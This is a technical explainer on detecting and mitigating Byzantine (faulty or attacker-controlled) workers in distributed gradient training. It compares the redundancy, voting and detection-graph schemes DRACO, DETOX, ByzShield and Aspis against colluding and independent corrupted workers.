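# Colluding and independent Byzantine workers in distributed training: what detection can guarantee

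## What a corrupted worker can do alone and what a group can do together

Distributed training splits the work of fitting a machine-learning model among many machines. One trusted machine, the server, holds the data and the current version of the model. The other machines, the workers, do most of the arithmetic and send their results back. This saves a lot of time, but the server relies on results it did not compute, and some of them may be wrong. A worker can return wrong results because its processor is damaged or because an attacker controls it. An attacker who controls several workers can also coordinate their wrong results, and how well the server can be protected depends a lot on whether the wrong results are coordinated.

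### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, each of which updates the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) once. At the start of a round, the server draws a batch, a random sample of the training examples, and splits it into *f* separate pieces called files. It sends the current parameters to *K* workers and assigns each worker one or more files. For each file, the worker computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that the server can use to change the parameters so that the error on that file shrinks. The server waits for all the workers, combines their gradients into one vector, usually by averaging, and subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters.

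The server may also give the same file to several workers. The number of workers that compute each file is the redundancy, *r*. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an example with *K* = 6 workers, *f* = 4 files and *r* = 3. Each worker computes *fr/K* = 4 × 3 / 6 = 2 files, and the cluster does three times the work it would do if only one worker computed each file.

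That extra work lets the server interpret disagreement between workers. Honest workers with different files return different gradients because their data differ, so an unusual gradient doesn't prove that a worker is corrupted. But honest workers with the same file and parameters should return exactly the same vector, so if two workers given the same inputs disagree, at least one is wrong. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) ensured that honest copies matched exactly in its implementation, and suggests grouping nearly equal vectors where rounding errors prevent an exact match.

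### Three numbers and a plain average

Suppose the model has a single parameter, so that a gradient is a number, and three honest workers would return 4, 5 and 6, which average to 5. If the third worker returns −24 instead, the average becomes −5, and the server takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction.

The worker sent −24 because it wanted an average of −5, which requires a total of −15, and the two honest values already add up to 9. The same subtraction works for any target and any number of workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad worker can force any outcome on any weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing what the others sent, and the proof assumes the attacker knows this. Without that knowledge, a worker can still wreck the round by sending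 a big enough number. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) pointed out that averaging a random subset of the gradients does not solve the problem, at least against an attacker who can see the server's random choices.

The median does better. The median of 4, 5 and −24 is 4, which is a little off, and it stays at 4 if the third worker sends minus a billion. Robust aggregation applies this idea by combining gradients with a rule that a minority of extreme values cannot move arbitrarily far. The server never identifies who sent the bad value. Detection is more ambitious because the server names the corrupted workers and excludes them. Blanchard and colleagues remark that if the server knew which worker was bad, it could still use averaging by giving that worker a weight of zero.

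### Broken machines and hostile ones

The literature calls a worker Byzantine if it may return any value, through a fault or by intent. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) lists power outages, faulty hardware, communication failures and attackers among the causes, and groups them because the different types of error are hard to quantify separately. This grouping is useful because a proof that holds when workers may return anything also holds when they return whatever a broken chip produces.

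Faulty chips do occur in practice. Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without any error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites a report from Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training a large language model. The usual causes are latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear, so a machine that computed correctly last week may return wrong results today. The damage can be hard to see. In the fault experiments of *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the training error often looked normal while the model drifted towards meaningfully different parameters.

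Still, the term "Byzantine" covers both faults and attacks, which behave differently. An attacker can choose its errors to suit the server's defence and the files other workers hold, while a faulty chip's errors depend on neither. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. This is a sensible remedy for a passing fault, but it looks much weaker against an attacker, who can keep updates from looking suspicious or send another false result when the server repeats the step. Conversely, a defence designed for the worst case may be unnecessary in a well-guarded data centre, where there may be no attacker.

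Coordination, rather than intent, makes corrupted workers harder to handle. An attacker who uses several machines clumsily may be no harder to handle than several broken machines. An attacker also doesn't need to own the machines. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) includes among attackers someone who only intercepts the messages between workers and server.

### What coordination adds

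An independent fault is a wrong result that a worker produces without regard to what other faulty workers return. Corrupted workers collude when they jointly choose what to return, where to lie or when to lie, and together they form a coalition. A defence may work against one of these forms of collusion but fail against another.

The simplest way for corrupted workers to collude is to agree on a false value. Suppose three workers, two of them corrupted, compute the gradient of the same file, and the true gradient is 5. If the corrupted workers return −24 and 300, the server receives three different answers and there is no majority. If both return −24, the wrong answer wins by two votes to one.

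Colluding workers need not send the same value. Blanchard and colleagues describe a rule in which the server picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose three honest workers send 4, 5 and 6. A fourth worker acting alone can never get a wrong number selected, because its own sum grows as it moves further from the honest values. Two corrupted workers can defeat the rule if one sends −35 and the other sends −5. The −35 won't be selected, but it pulls the average of all five numbers to −5. The server then picks −5, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances.

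An attacker may also be able to choose which workers to corrupt. Suppose six workers are split into two groups of three, each group votes on its own file, and two of the six workers are corrupted. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 put both corrupted workers in the same group, where they can outvote the honest member. A randomly chosen pair can therefore corrupt a file's result 40% of the time, while an attacker who knows the groups can always pick a pair that does. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume an omniscient adversary that knows the task assignment and the model in every round and may corrupt a different set of workers each time. Even a coalition that cannot choose its members can answer honestly on every file where it would lose the vote, which gives the server fewer disagreements to work with.

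Corrupted workers can also pool their data. They hold genuine training data, and together they can use it to estimate what the honest workers are about to send. Baruch and colleagues showed that this estimate can be good enough to hide a harmful value among the honest workers' values, even when the corrupted workers can't see the honest workers' data.

Finally, a coalition can coordinate over rounds. Suppose honest gradients scatter around the truth by about 1, and the corrupted workers always lean 0.1 in the same direction. In any one round, the lean is too small to distinguish from the scatter. But random scatter partly cancels, so over *T* rounds it adds up to only about √*T*, while the lean adds up to 0.1*T*. Both reach 10 after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 rounds the lean has reached 1,000 and the scatter only 100. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves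 that rules without memory, which use only the current round's gradients, can fail to reach the right answer for this reason. The algorithm in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same accumulation for detection, by keeping running totals and marking the workers that drift away from the rest.

Running totals help only if corrupted workers stay corrupted from one round to the next, because an attacker who can move to new machines leaves its bad record on the old ones. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) distinguishes the static setting, in which the same workers stay honest throughout, from one in which the corrupted set changes between rounds. Chen, Su and Xu also allow the set to change.

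### What "independent" means, and to whom

Papers in this field use "independent" and "random" to mean different things, so their guarantees are easy to misread. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy define independent attackers as workers that do not collude and that try to corrupt every file they hold. A worker that corrupts one file in ten, without coordinating with any other worker, is independent in the everyday sense but falls outside their definition.

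Randomness can also determine which workers are corrupted. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy describe two earlier schemes, DETOX and DRACO, as assuming that adversaries can attack only a random set of workers. This description fits DETOX, although Rajput and colleagues explicitly let the corrupted workers collude once they have been randomly assigned to groups. It is hard to reconcile with the original DRACO paper, in which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) let all corrupted workers collaborate. Their guarantee covers any set of corrupted workers up to a given size, however the attacker chose it.

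In coded computation, the server encodes the tasks so that it can locate and remove errors algebraically. Work in this area uses "independent" in another sense, one that is compatible with collusion. In *Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (2025), colluding workers use a private channel to choose where in their results to put errors, but the errors themselves are statistically independent of one another.

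### Two groups, one set of reports

Coordination also sets a limit that the server cannot overcome with any rule based only on the workers' reports. Suppose two workers process the same file, and one reports a gradient of 5 while the other reports −5. The true gradient could be 5, with the second worker lying, or −5, with the first lying. The server receives the same two numbers in both cases, so any such rule must give the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

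Adding workers and files does not help the server identify the corrupted workers if the two sides remain equal in size. If workers A and B agree on every file, C and D agree on every file, and the two pairs disagree with each other, the reports are consistent with either pair being corrupted. The server needs other information to tell which pair is honest. For example, it could recompute a file itself or know from another source that A is honest.

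Chen, Wang and colleagues used this argument to derive the minimum number of copies of each file. Suppose *q* workers are corrupted and the server gives some file to only 2*q* workers. Let the true gradient be either all ones or all minus ones. In the first case *q* corrupted workers report minus ones, and in the second the other *q* are corrupted and report ones. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it cannot tell which gradient is correct. To recover the exact gradient whatever the attacker does, it therefore needs *r* ≥ 2*q* + 1 copies of every file. Since *r* cannot exceed the number of workers *K*, a majority of the workers must also be honest.

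An honest majority is not enough to identify the corrupted workers. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy give an example with seven workers, three of them corrupted. The three agree with one honest worker on everything and dispute the answers of the other three. This creates two groups of four, each with no internal disagreement, and one honest worker belongs to both.

Faulty workers acting independently would almost never return the same wrong value. Suppose each one returns one of *M* wrong values, all equally likely. The chance that *m* such workers all return the same one is 1/*M*^(*m*−1). With 1,000 possible values and three workers, that is one in a million. A real gradient can have millions of entries, so the number of possible wrong values is far larger than 1,000.

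The calculation assumes that the errors have no common cause. Two machines with the same software bug may return the same wrong vector without any contact. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, two crashed workers also match, because the server replaces each missing reply with a vector of zeros. A server that compares copies would do better to discard missing replies than to count them as votes.

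### Counting the damage

Some file gradients may still be wrong after detection and voting. If *c* of the *f* gradients are wrong, the corrupted fraction is *c/f*. The natural baseline is a cluster without redundancy, where each of the *K* workers has one file of its own. Then *f* = *K*, and *q* corrupted workers corrupt exactly *q* files, so the corrupted fraction is *q/K*. With 15 workers, 3 of them corrupted, it is 0.2.

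Coordination cannot raise this baseline, because any set of *q* workers spoils the same number of files. It can only make the spoiled gradients more harmful. Once the server repeats files and takes votes, coordination also affects how many files are spoiled. A scheme that multiplies the computation by *r* should at least reduce the fraction of spoiled files below *q/K*.

The corrupted fraction is still a crude measure, because it gives a gradient that is slightly off the same weight as one that points backwards. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy use it as a proxy for the trained model's accuracy, based on their experiments, but the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports some hardware faults whose large immediate effect fades during training, and others that bias later updates and cause lasting damage. The rule that combines the gradients matters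 just as much. With a plain average, a corrupted fraction of 1/15 is enough to let one worker control the whole update, while a median may barely change.

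## Voting in groups: DRACO, DETOX and ByzShield

When several workers compute the same file, the server can let them vote on its gradient. Honest copies match exactly, so a false gradient wins a majority only if corrupted workers hold more than half of the copies and return the same wrong vector. If the number of copies *r* is odd, that takes (*r* + 1)/2 workers, such as two out of three or three out of five. DRACO, DETOX and ByzShield all rely on this vote. DRACO makes enough copies that corrupted workers can never win. DETOX makes fewer copies and relies on chance to keep corrupted workers apart, while ByzShield arranges the files so that no small set of workers shares many of them.

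### DRACO: enough copies to win every vote

In DRACO, Chen and colleagues set *r* = 2*q* + 1. The simplest version splits the workers into *K/r* groups and gives each group one file. With *K* = 15 and *q* = 2, there are three groups of five. Even if both corrupted workers land in the same group, they lose the vote three to two. The server adds up the three winning vectors and gets exactly the sum an honest cluster would have produced.

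The trained model is therefore identical to the one that honest workers would have trained, and any proof that the training method works on honest machines still holds. The corrupted fraction stays 0 whether the corrupted workers fail independently or collude, even if they know all the data and the defence and have unlimited computing power.

If only 2*q* workers hold a file, *q* liars can produce a tie that the server cannot break. Chen and colleagues proved that no message format prevents this, even if each worker sends a weighted sum of several gradients, as in an error-correcting code. Workers without the file send the same messages whatever its gradient is, and *q* of the 2*q* workers that hold it can send exactly what they would honestly have sent for a different gradient, so the server cannot tell which half is lying. The argument applies to each file separately, so extra copies of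 one file can't make up for too few copies of another.

Fewer copies are enough if faults are independent and faulty workers never return matching wrong vectors. Any two matching vectors are then correct, so the server needs only two honest copies of each file. With *q* + 2 copies, at least two are always honest. The server would have to accept the most common answer instead of requiring a strict majority, but five faulty workers would then require 7 copies instead of 11. The extra *q* − 1 copies needed for a strict majority protect against workers that collude to return the same wrong vector.

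Chen and colleagues also describe a version of DRACO without groups or votes. It arranges *K* files in a circle and gives each worker 2*q* + 1 consecutive files. Each worker returns a weighted sum of its gradients, with weights chosen so that honest messages always satisfy 2*q* known equations. When the server plugs the received messages into those equations, the honest parts cancel and the remainder depends only on the errors. If at most *q* workers sent errors, the server can use the remainder to identify them, drop them and reconstruct the full sum from the other workers. To save time, the server reduces each worker's vector to one number for this check by adding up its entries with random weights. It would miss an error only if the error's weighted entries added up to zero, which has probability zero. This version needs as many copies of each file as the vote does, but it also identifies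 the corrupted workers.

Both versions multiply the computation by 2*q* + 1. In the extreme case of 15 workers with 7 corrupted, *r* is 15, so every worker computes the whole batch and the cluster does no more useful work than a single honest machine.

How much the extra computation slows training depends on how much of each round is spent on communication. Chen and colleagues ran DRACO on 45 rented cloud machines plus a server. In every round they picked five workers at random to send either a constant vector or their true gradient multiplied by −100. In the constant-vector runs with ResNet-152, a large image classifier, the computing time per round rose from 1.6 seconds with plain averaging to 20.8 with DRACO. The total time per round rose proportionally less, from about 30 seconds, nearly all of it communication, to about 68. On a cluster with faster links, the extra computation would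 slow training proportionally more.

Chen and colleagues mainly compared DRACO with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the received vectors is smallest. A round with the median took about 254 seconds, of which the server spent 212 computing the median. Much of DRACO's speed advantage thus came from avoiding this one slow calculation, and a faster robust rule would narrow the gap. DRACO was also more accurate in some cases. When the researchers trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, DRACO reached 90% accuracy under the reversed-gradient attack, while the geometric median never did.

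### DETOX: random groups and a second filter

Exact recovery requires more copies of each file as the number of corrupted workers grows. A cluster of 6,000 workers with 64 corrupted ones would need 129 copies of every file. In DETOX, Rajput and colleagues accept that corrupted workers may win a few votes and deal with the wrong results afterwards.

Before training starts, the server randomly assigns the workers to groups of *r* and keeps those groups for the whole run. In each round, every group computes one file and the server takes a majority vote within the group. If no vector has a majority, the server records a vector of zeros. It then splits the *K/r* results into several sets, averages each set and combines the averages with a robust rule such as a median.

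The vote filters well because a lone corrupted worker in a group achieves nothing. If a small share *ε* = *q/K* of the workers is corrupted, a group of three needs two of them, which happens with a probability of roughly 3*ε*². A group of five needs three, and the probability drops to roughly 10*ε*³. Each extra pair of copies brings another factor of *ε*. Rajput and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For *r* of at least 5, *K* of at least 2*r* and *ε* below 1/40, the expected number of corrupted votes is at most

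(2*q/r*) × (40*ε*(1 − *ε*))^((*r*−1)/2).

The quantity in the brackets is below 1, so the bound falls exponentially as *r* grows, while the number of votes falls only in proportion to 1/*r*.

The bound is very loose. For 1,000 workers with 10 corrupted and *r* = 5, it gives 0.63 corrupted votes. Counting the possible groupings directly gives an expected 0.0014, so only about one random grouping in 700 would give the corrupted workers a vote. Rajput and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The condition that fewer than one worker in 40 is corrupted also comes from those constants, and the method doesn't suddenly stop working when more are corrupted.

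The reduction in copies is still large. By the same analysis, if at most one worker in 80 is corrupted, *r* = 3 + 2 log₂ *q* copies are enough to keep the expected number of corrupted votes at or below 1. For the 64 corrupted workers among 6,000, that means 15 copies instead of 129, and at most one of the 400 votes is expected to be corrupted.

The proof counts every group with a corrupted majority as lost, so it holds even if the corrupted workers collude on what they return and know the model and the loss function. It does require group membership to be random relative to which workers are corrupted. This condition is met if workers are corrupted at random, or if an attacker must choose which machines to corrupt before the server draws the groups and cannot change them later.

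### Fifteen workers in groups of three

That condition matters a great deal in, for example, a cluster of 15 workers split into five groups of three, with four workers corrupted. If the four are in different groups, each is outvoted and the corrupted fraction is 0. If an attacker who knows the groups corrupts two workers in each of two groups, it wins two of the five votes and the corrupted fraction is 0.4.

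If positions are random, a group is equally likely to be any of the 455 possible sets of three workers out of 15. Of these sets, 66 contain exactly two of the four corrupted workers and 4 contain three, so the group has a corrupted majority with probability 70/455, or about 0.154. This probability is the same for every group, so it is also the expected corrupted fraction. With six corrupted workers, the best case is 0.2, because at least one of the five groups must contain two of them. The expected fraction is 155/455, or about 0.341, and the worst case is 0.6.

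Without redundancy, four corrupted workers would spoil 4/15 of the gradients, or 0.267, and six would spoil 0.4. The vote is therefore worthwhile if the corrupted workers are placed at random, but if an attacker picks their positions, the server triples the computation and ends up with a larger fraction of corrupted gradients than it would without the vote.

The reason is that an attacker who can choose which workers to corrupt wastes none of them. In a cluster without redundancy, each corrupted worker spoils one file out of *K*. In a grouped cluster, (*r* + 1)/2 workers spoil one file out of *K/r*, which makes each of them 2*r*/(*r* + 1) times as damaging. This factor is 1.5 for groups of three and approaches 2 as groups get larger. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy proposed this attack against both DETOX and DRACO, which use the same groups. It works against DETOX but fails against DRACO as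 long as the number of corrupted workers stays within the limit that DRACO's groups allow for. Konstantinidis and colleagues later found that corrupting the majority in two chosen groups out of five was enough to stop DETOX from training an accurate model.

The expected value of 0.154 is an average, and some placements of the corrupted workers are worse. With four corrupted workers at random positions, there is a 30% chance that they win no vote, a 64% chance that they win one and a 7% chance that they win two. DETOX never redraws its groups, so if the same workers stay corrupted, the outcome is the same in every round. About one cluster in fifteen would then lose 40% of its gradients in every round, even though no attacker chose the positions.

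An attacker could also learn the groups if they stay fixed. Workers in the same group receive the same file, so a coalition that can move between machines could compare files over several rounds, work out the groups and then take over the machines it wants. Redrawing the groups in every round, after the attacker has chosen its machines, would restore the randomness that the theorem needs.

### When the wrong answers differ

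All these figures assume that the corrupted workers in a group agree on a false vector. If two faulty workers in a group of three return different wrong vectors, no vector has a majority and the server records zeros, so the file is lost but no false gradient enters the update.

Losing a file does much less harm than corrupting it. If the server averages four true gradients with one vector of zeros, it gets four fifths of the average of the four, which is a shorter step in the same direction. It could avoid shortening the step by leaving the file out and dividing by four. With four independent faults among 15 workers, the expected fraction of lost files is 0.154, and the corrupted fraction is practically 0. A coalition of the same four workers in the same positions corrupts every file that the independent faults would have lost.

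This benefit depends on how the server treats a failed vote. The ByzShield software accepts the most common vector, even without a majority. When three vectors appear once each, that rule cannot distinguish the honest one. In larger groups it has an advantage over DETOX's rule, because it accepts two matching honest copies over three faulty ones that all differ. A server could combine the strengths of both rules by accepting the most common vector and discarding the file in a tie.

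### What the second filter adds

A few false vectors can still win the vote in DETOX. Rajput and colleagues proved that averaging the winning vectors in sets, then taking a median of the averages, brings the error close to the smallest that any method could achieve, even with no corrupted workers. This error does not grow with the corrupted share, provided the share is small enough for the vote to work. But the theorem is about very large clusters. For the geometric median, a guarantee that holds with 98% probability requires about 590 averages, and so at least 590 groups.

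The experiments used a much smaller cluster of 45 workers in 15 groups of three, with five workers corrupted. That is one worker in nine, far above the theorem's limit of one in 40, so the proof does not cover these runs. The corrupted workers used the attack by Baruch and colleagues, in which corrupted workers pool their data and hide a harmful value among the honest ones. Adding DETOX to the median raised accuracy from 43.7% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.6% to 59.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

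These are big improvements, but random placement weakened the attackers. If five workers out of 45 are corrupted at random, there is about a 60% chance that no two of them share a group, in which case no false vector survives the vote. An attacker who chose the positions could always win two of the 15 votes, a corrupted fraction of 0.133, compared with 0.111 in a cluster without redundancy.

The vote also saves the server some work. Robust rules that compare every pair of vectors need about a ninth as many comparisons for 15 votes as for 45 gradients. Rajput and colleagues report rounds up to three times faster than with the robust rules alone, even though the workers do three times as much computation.

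### ByzShield: workers that share few files

Groups are easy to capture because workers in the same group share all their files. In ByzShield, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy keep the vote but spread the files so that any two workers share very few. The attacker may know the whole assignment and choose any *q* workers.

For 15 workers and three copies, the server splits the batch into 25 files and places them on a grid with five rows and five columns, both numbered from 0 to 4. It divides the workers into three teams of five. In team 1, each worker takes the five files for which row + column leaves a particular remainder when divided by 5. Team 2 uses 2 × row + column in the same way, and team 3 uses 3 × row + column. Each file therefore goes to exactly one worker in each team, which makes three copies. Two workers in the same team share no files. Two workers in different teams share exactly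 one, because their two equations have exactly one solution on the grid. (Each team's remainders form what mathematicians call a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column.)

Two corrupted workers can now corrupt at most 1 file out of 25, instead of 1 out of 5. Four corrupted workers form six pairs, but with only three teams, at least two of the four must be teammates, who share no files. That leaves at most five pairs that can each corrupt a file, so the worst case is a corrupted fraction of 5/25 = 0.2, half of what the same attacker achieves against groups. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy confirmed the maximum of five by trying all 1,365 ways to choose four workers.

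### The general bound

Counting pairs works for this small example, but larger clusters and larger *r* need a more general argument. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy use expander graphs. Their graph has the workers on one side and the files on the other, with a line from each worker to each of its files. It is a good expander if every small set of workers connects to many different files. A small set of corrupted workers then has few files in common, so it wins few votes.

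The number *μ*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the files are spread. It is the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how many files each pair of workers shares, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors.) When *μ* = 1, the diagram splits into disconnected pieces, as with the groups in DRACO and DETOX. The Latin-square design achieves *μ* = 1/*r*.

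Let *l* be the number of files that each worker computes. By a known result on expanders, *q* workers together hold at least

*β* = (*ql/r*) / (*μ* + (1 − *μ*)*q/K*)

different files. If *μ* = 1, this is just *ql/r*, the smallest number possible, since *q* workers hold *ql* copies and no file has more than *r*. As *μ* gets smaller, *β* rises.

The rest of the argument is bookkeeping. The corrupted workers hold *ql* copies in total. To corrupt a file, they must hold at least (*r* + 1)/2 of its copies. Each of their other files uses up at least one copy. If they corrupt *c* files and hold at least *β* different files, then

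*ql* ≥ *c*(*r* + 1)/2 + (*β* − *c*).

Rearranging gives the bound on the number of corrupted files:

*c* ≤ (*ql* − *β*) / ((*r* − 1)/2).

For the 15-worker example, *l* = 5, *r* = 3 and *μ* = 1/3. Four corrupted workers hold 20 copies. The formula gives *β* = 6.67/0.511, or about 13.04 different files, so *c* is at most 20 − 13.04 = 6.96. Since *c* is a whole number, it can be no more than 6, which is close to the true worst case of 5. The bound matters more for larger clusters, where exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. With 35 workers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy stopped the search at 13 corrupted workers, which already means about 1.5 billion combinations. The search found 20 corrupted files in that case, compared with a bound of 27.

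For the Latin-square design, dividing the bound by the number of files gives a corrupted fraction of at most 2*r*(*q/K*)² / (1 + (*r* − 1)*q/K*). When few workers are corrupted, this bound shrinks with the square of their share, so halving their number cuts it to roughly a quarter. In a grouped cluster, the attacker's success shrinks only in proportion to the share of workers corrupted.

### How the fractions compare

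The table below gives the corrupted fraction for 15 workers. The column for random positions comes from counting trios of workers, as above, and assumes that the corrupted workers agree on false vectors. The other columns are from Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy.

| Corrupted workers | No redundancy | Three copies, random positions (expected) | Groups of three, chosen positions | ByzShield, chosen positions |
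|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The random column applies to both groups and ByzShield. Each file has three holders, and if four of the 15 workers are corrupted at random, the chance that at least two of the holders are corrupted is 70/455, or about 0.154, whichever three workers hold the file. ByzShield therefore doesn't reduce the average damage from randomly placed corrupted workers, but it does reduce how much an attacker gains by choosing their positions. If the attacker picks the best positions for the four workers, the fraction of files with at least two corrupted holders rises to 0.2 under ByzShield and 0.4 in a grouped cluster.

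Averaged over the table's rows, ByzShield's worst case is 36% lower than with groups. But with six or more corrupted workers, it too does worse than a cluster without redundancy, because once 40% of the workers are corrupted, a coalition wins so many three-way votes that voting helps it. ByzShield's bound limits how much the vote can lose, and lowering the worst case much further requires a different kind of defence. Aspis, for example, adds detection and keeps the worst case to 0.062 with four corrupted workers at the same *K* and *r*.

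### ByzShield in training

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested ByzShield by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mostly with 25 workers, 25 files and five copies of each file. After the votes, the server took the entry-by-entry median of the winning gradients. For every scheme, the researchers corrupted the workers that would do the most damage, so DETOX faced an attacker that its assumptions rule out.

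Against the attack by Baruch and colleagues, with either three or five corrupted workers, ByzShield's accuracy was on average at least 20% higher than that of DETOX or of a median without redundancy. The corrupted fractions were 0.04 and 0.08 for ByzShield, 0.12 and 0.2 for the plain median, and 0.2 in both cases for DETOX. When nine corrupted workers reversed their gradients, the attacker won 60% of the votes in DETOX, and the model stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. In ByzShield, the attacker won the votes on 36% of the files, and the model still reached a fairly high accuracy.

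The corrupted fraction predicted most, but not all, of these results. In the same test with nine corrupted workers, Multi-Krum, a robust rule that favours gradients close to their neighbours, did better than ByzShield without using any redundancy. Both had a corrupted fraction of 0.36, so the difference must come from how they combined the gradients. ByzShield used the median for convenience, and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest that a more elaborate rule might improve its results.

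The extra protection makes training much slower. In one comparison with three corrupted workers, a full training run took 3.14 hours with the plain median, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.81 hours with ByzShield. Both DETOX and ByzShield multiply the computation by five, so computation alone does not explain the gap between them. A DETOX worker adds up its gradients and sends one vector, while a ByzShield worker must send a separate vector for each of its five files because a different group of workers votes on each file. The server then has more votes to count and combine.

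ByzShield does not identify the corrupted workers. In DRACO, the honest workers always win, so any worker that loses a vote must be corrupted. With fewer copies, this no longer follows, because corrupted workers can win some votes. Suppose the four corrupted workers in the 15-worker example lie only on the five files they can win and answer honestly on the rest. Every disputed vote then goes two to one against an honest worker, and a server that expelled the losers would expel only honest workers. ByzShield avoids this mistake by expelling nobody. It settles each file by its own vote and ignores which workers disagreed with each other, so the same four workers can keep corrupting a fifth of the gradients throughout training.

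## Aspis: catching independent workers and bounding a coalition

Unlike ByzShield, *Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) expels workers, and it identifies them by more than lost votes. The server compares every pair of workers across the whole batch and looks for a large set of workers that never contradict one another. A liar can pick files on which it will win the vote, but it still contradicts every honest worker that holds one of those files, and contradicting too many of them exposes it.

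Konstantinidis and colleagues analyse Aspis against two kinds of adversary. If the corrupted workers act independently and return wrong results for every file, the server identifies all of them. If they collude, they can avoid being identified, but only by returning correct results for some files where they could have won the vote. The paper gives a formula for the resulting limit on the damage.

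### One file for every trio of workers

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Aspis splits the batch into *f* = C(*K*, *r*) files and gives one file to each possible set of *r* workers. With *K* = 7 workers and *r* = 3, there are 35 trios, so there are 35 files. The workers are labeled U1 to U7, and {1,2,3} is the file that U1, U2 and U3 share. Each worker belongs to 15 trios, so it computes 15 files. Any two workers share five files, one with each of the other five workers as the third holder.

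ByzShield keeps such overlaps small, while Aspis gives every pair of workers the same overlap, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which workers to corrupt. Whichever three of the seven are corrupted, 4 files have no corrupted holder, 18 have one, 12 have two and 1 has three. If the server relied only on voting, three colluding workers would win the vote on 13 of the 35 files, a fraction of 0.371.

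Aspis's assignment helps even before the server tries to detect corrupted workers. With 15 workers, four of them corrupted, a coalition would win 0.154 of the votes whichever four it controlled. With groups of three, that figure is only the average, and ByzShield's worst case is 0.2.

The drawback is the number of files, which is 455 for a cluster of 15 workers, 1,330 for 21 and 2,024 for 24. The total computation is still only three times that of a cluster without redundancy, because the files shrink as their number grows. But, as in ByzShield, each worker has to send a separate gradient for each of its files, or 91 vectors per round with 15 workers and 253 with 24.

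### The detection graph

After receiving the gradients, the server draws a graph with one point for each worker. It joins two workers with a line, called an edge, if their gradients match on every file they share. In the example, two workers share five files, so a mismatch on any one of them leaves the pair without an edge.

A single missing edge doesn't show which of the two workers is wrong, but you can learn more from the whole graph. Honest workers always match, so every pair of them is joined by an edge. Graph theory calls such a set of points a clique. If *q* of the *K* workers are corrupted, the honest ones form a clique of *K* − *q* members, and each has at least *K* − *q* − 1 edges. A worker with fewer edges must be corrupted. With three corrupted workers out of seven, for example, the honest clique has four members, and any worker with fewer than three edges must be corrupted.

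The server lists the largest cliques in the graph. If one clique is larger than all the others, the server treats its members as honest and everyone else as corrupted. It then takes one accepted worker's copy of each file and averages these gradients. If two or more cliques tie for the largest, detection fails for that round. The server then holds a majority vote on each file among all *r* holders and combines the winning gradients with a median, which is more robust than an average.

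No known algorithm finds the largest clique quickly on every graph, but on these graphs the search takes almost no time. In timing tests with 50 workers and five copies of each file, Konstantinidis and colleagues listed the cliques in about two milliseconds or less. Building the graph took around 15 seconds, because 50 workers make 1,225 pairs and each pair shares 17,296 files, which gives the server about 21 million comparisons to make. With 100 workers and three copies, there are fewer than half a million comparisons, and building the graph took 4 seconds.

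The server also needs a rule for when two vectors match. Honest copies were always identical on CPUs, but on GPUs rounding made them differ by less than one part in a million. The researchers therefore accepted two vectors as equal if the length of their difference was at most a hundred-thousandth of the longer vector's length. Even the subtle attack by Baruch and colleagues produced differences at least 100,000 times larger. A dishonest worker could hide a change smaller than the tolerance, but it would barely affect the update.

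The server builds a new graph in every round, so moving to different machines between rounds doesn't help an attacker avoid detection. However, it also means the server doesn't use a worker's past behaviour as evidence against it.

### Workers that lie on their own

Suppose U1, U2 and U3 are corrupted, and each independently returns a wrong gradient for every file it holds. U1 shares files with all four honest workers and disagrees with each of them, so it has no edge to any of them. The corrupted workers' errors also differ from one another, so U1 has no edges at all. The same is true of U2 and U3. The only large clique is {U4, U5, U6, U7}, and the server correctly expels the other three workers.

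Corrupted workers can win a vote in DETOX by agreeing on a false value, but Aspis would still detect them here. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy include this case in their weaker attack, with corrupted workers returning the same false vector on the files they share. Each corrupted worker then has edges to the other two, but an honest worker has at least three edges. In general, a worker that contradicts all the honest workers has at most *q* − 1 edges, which is less than an honest worker's minimum of *K* − *q* − 1 whenever corrupted workers are a minority.

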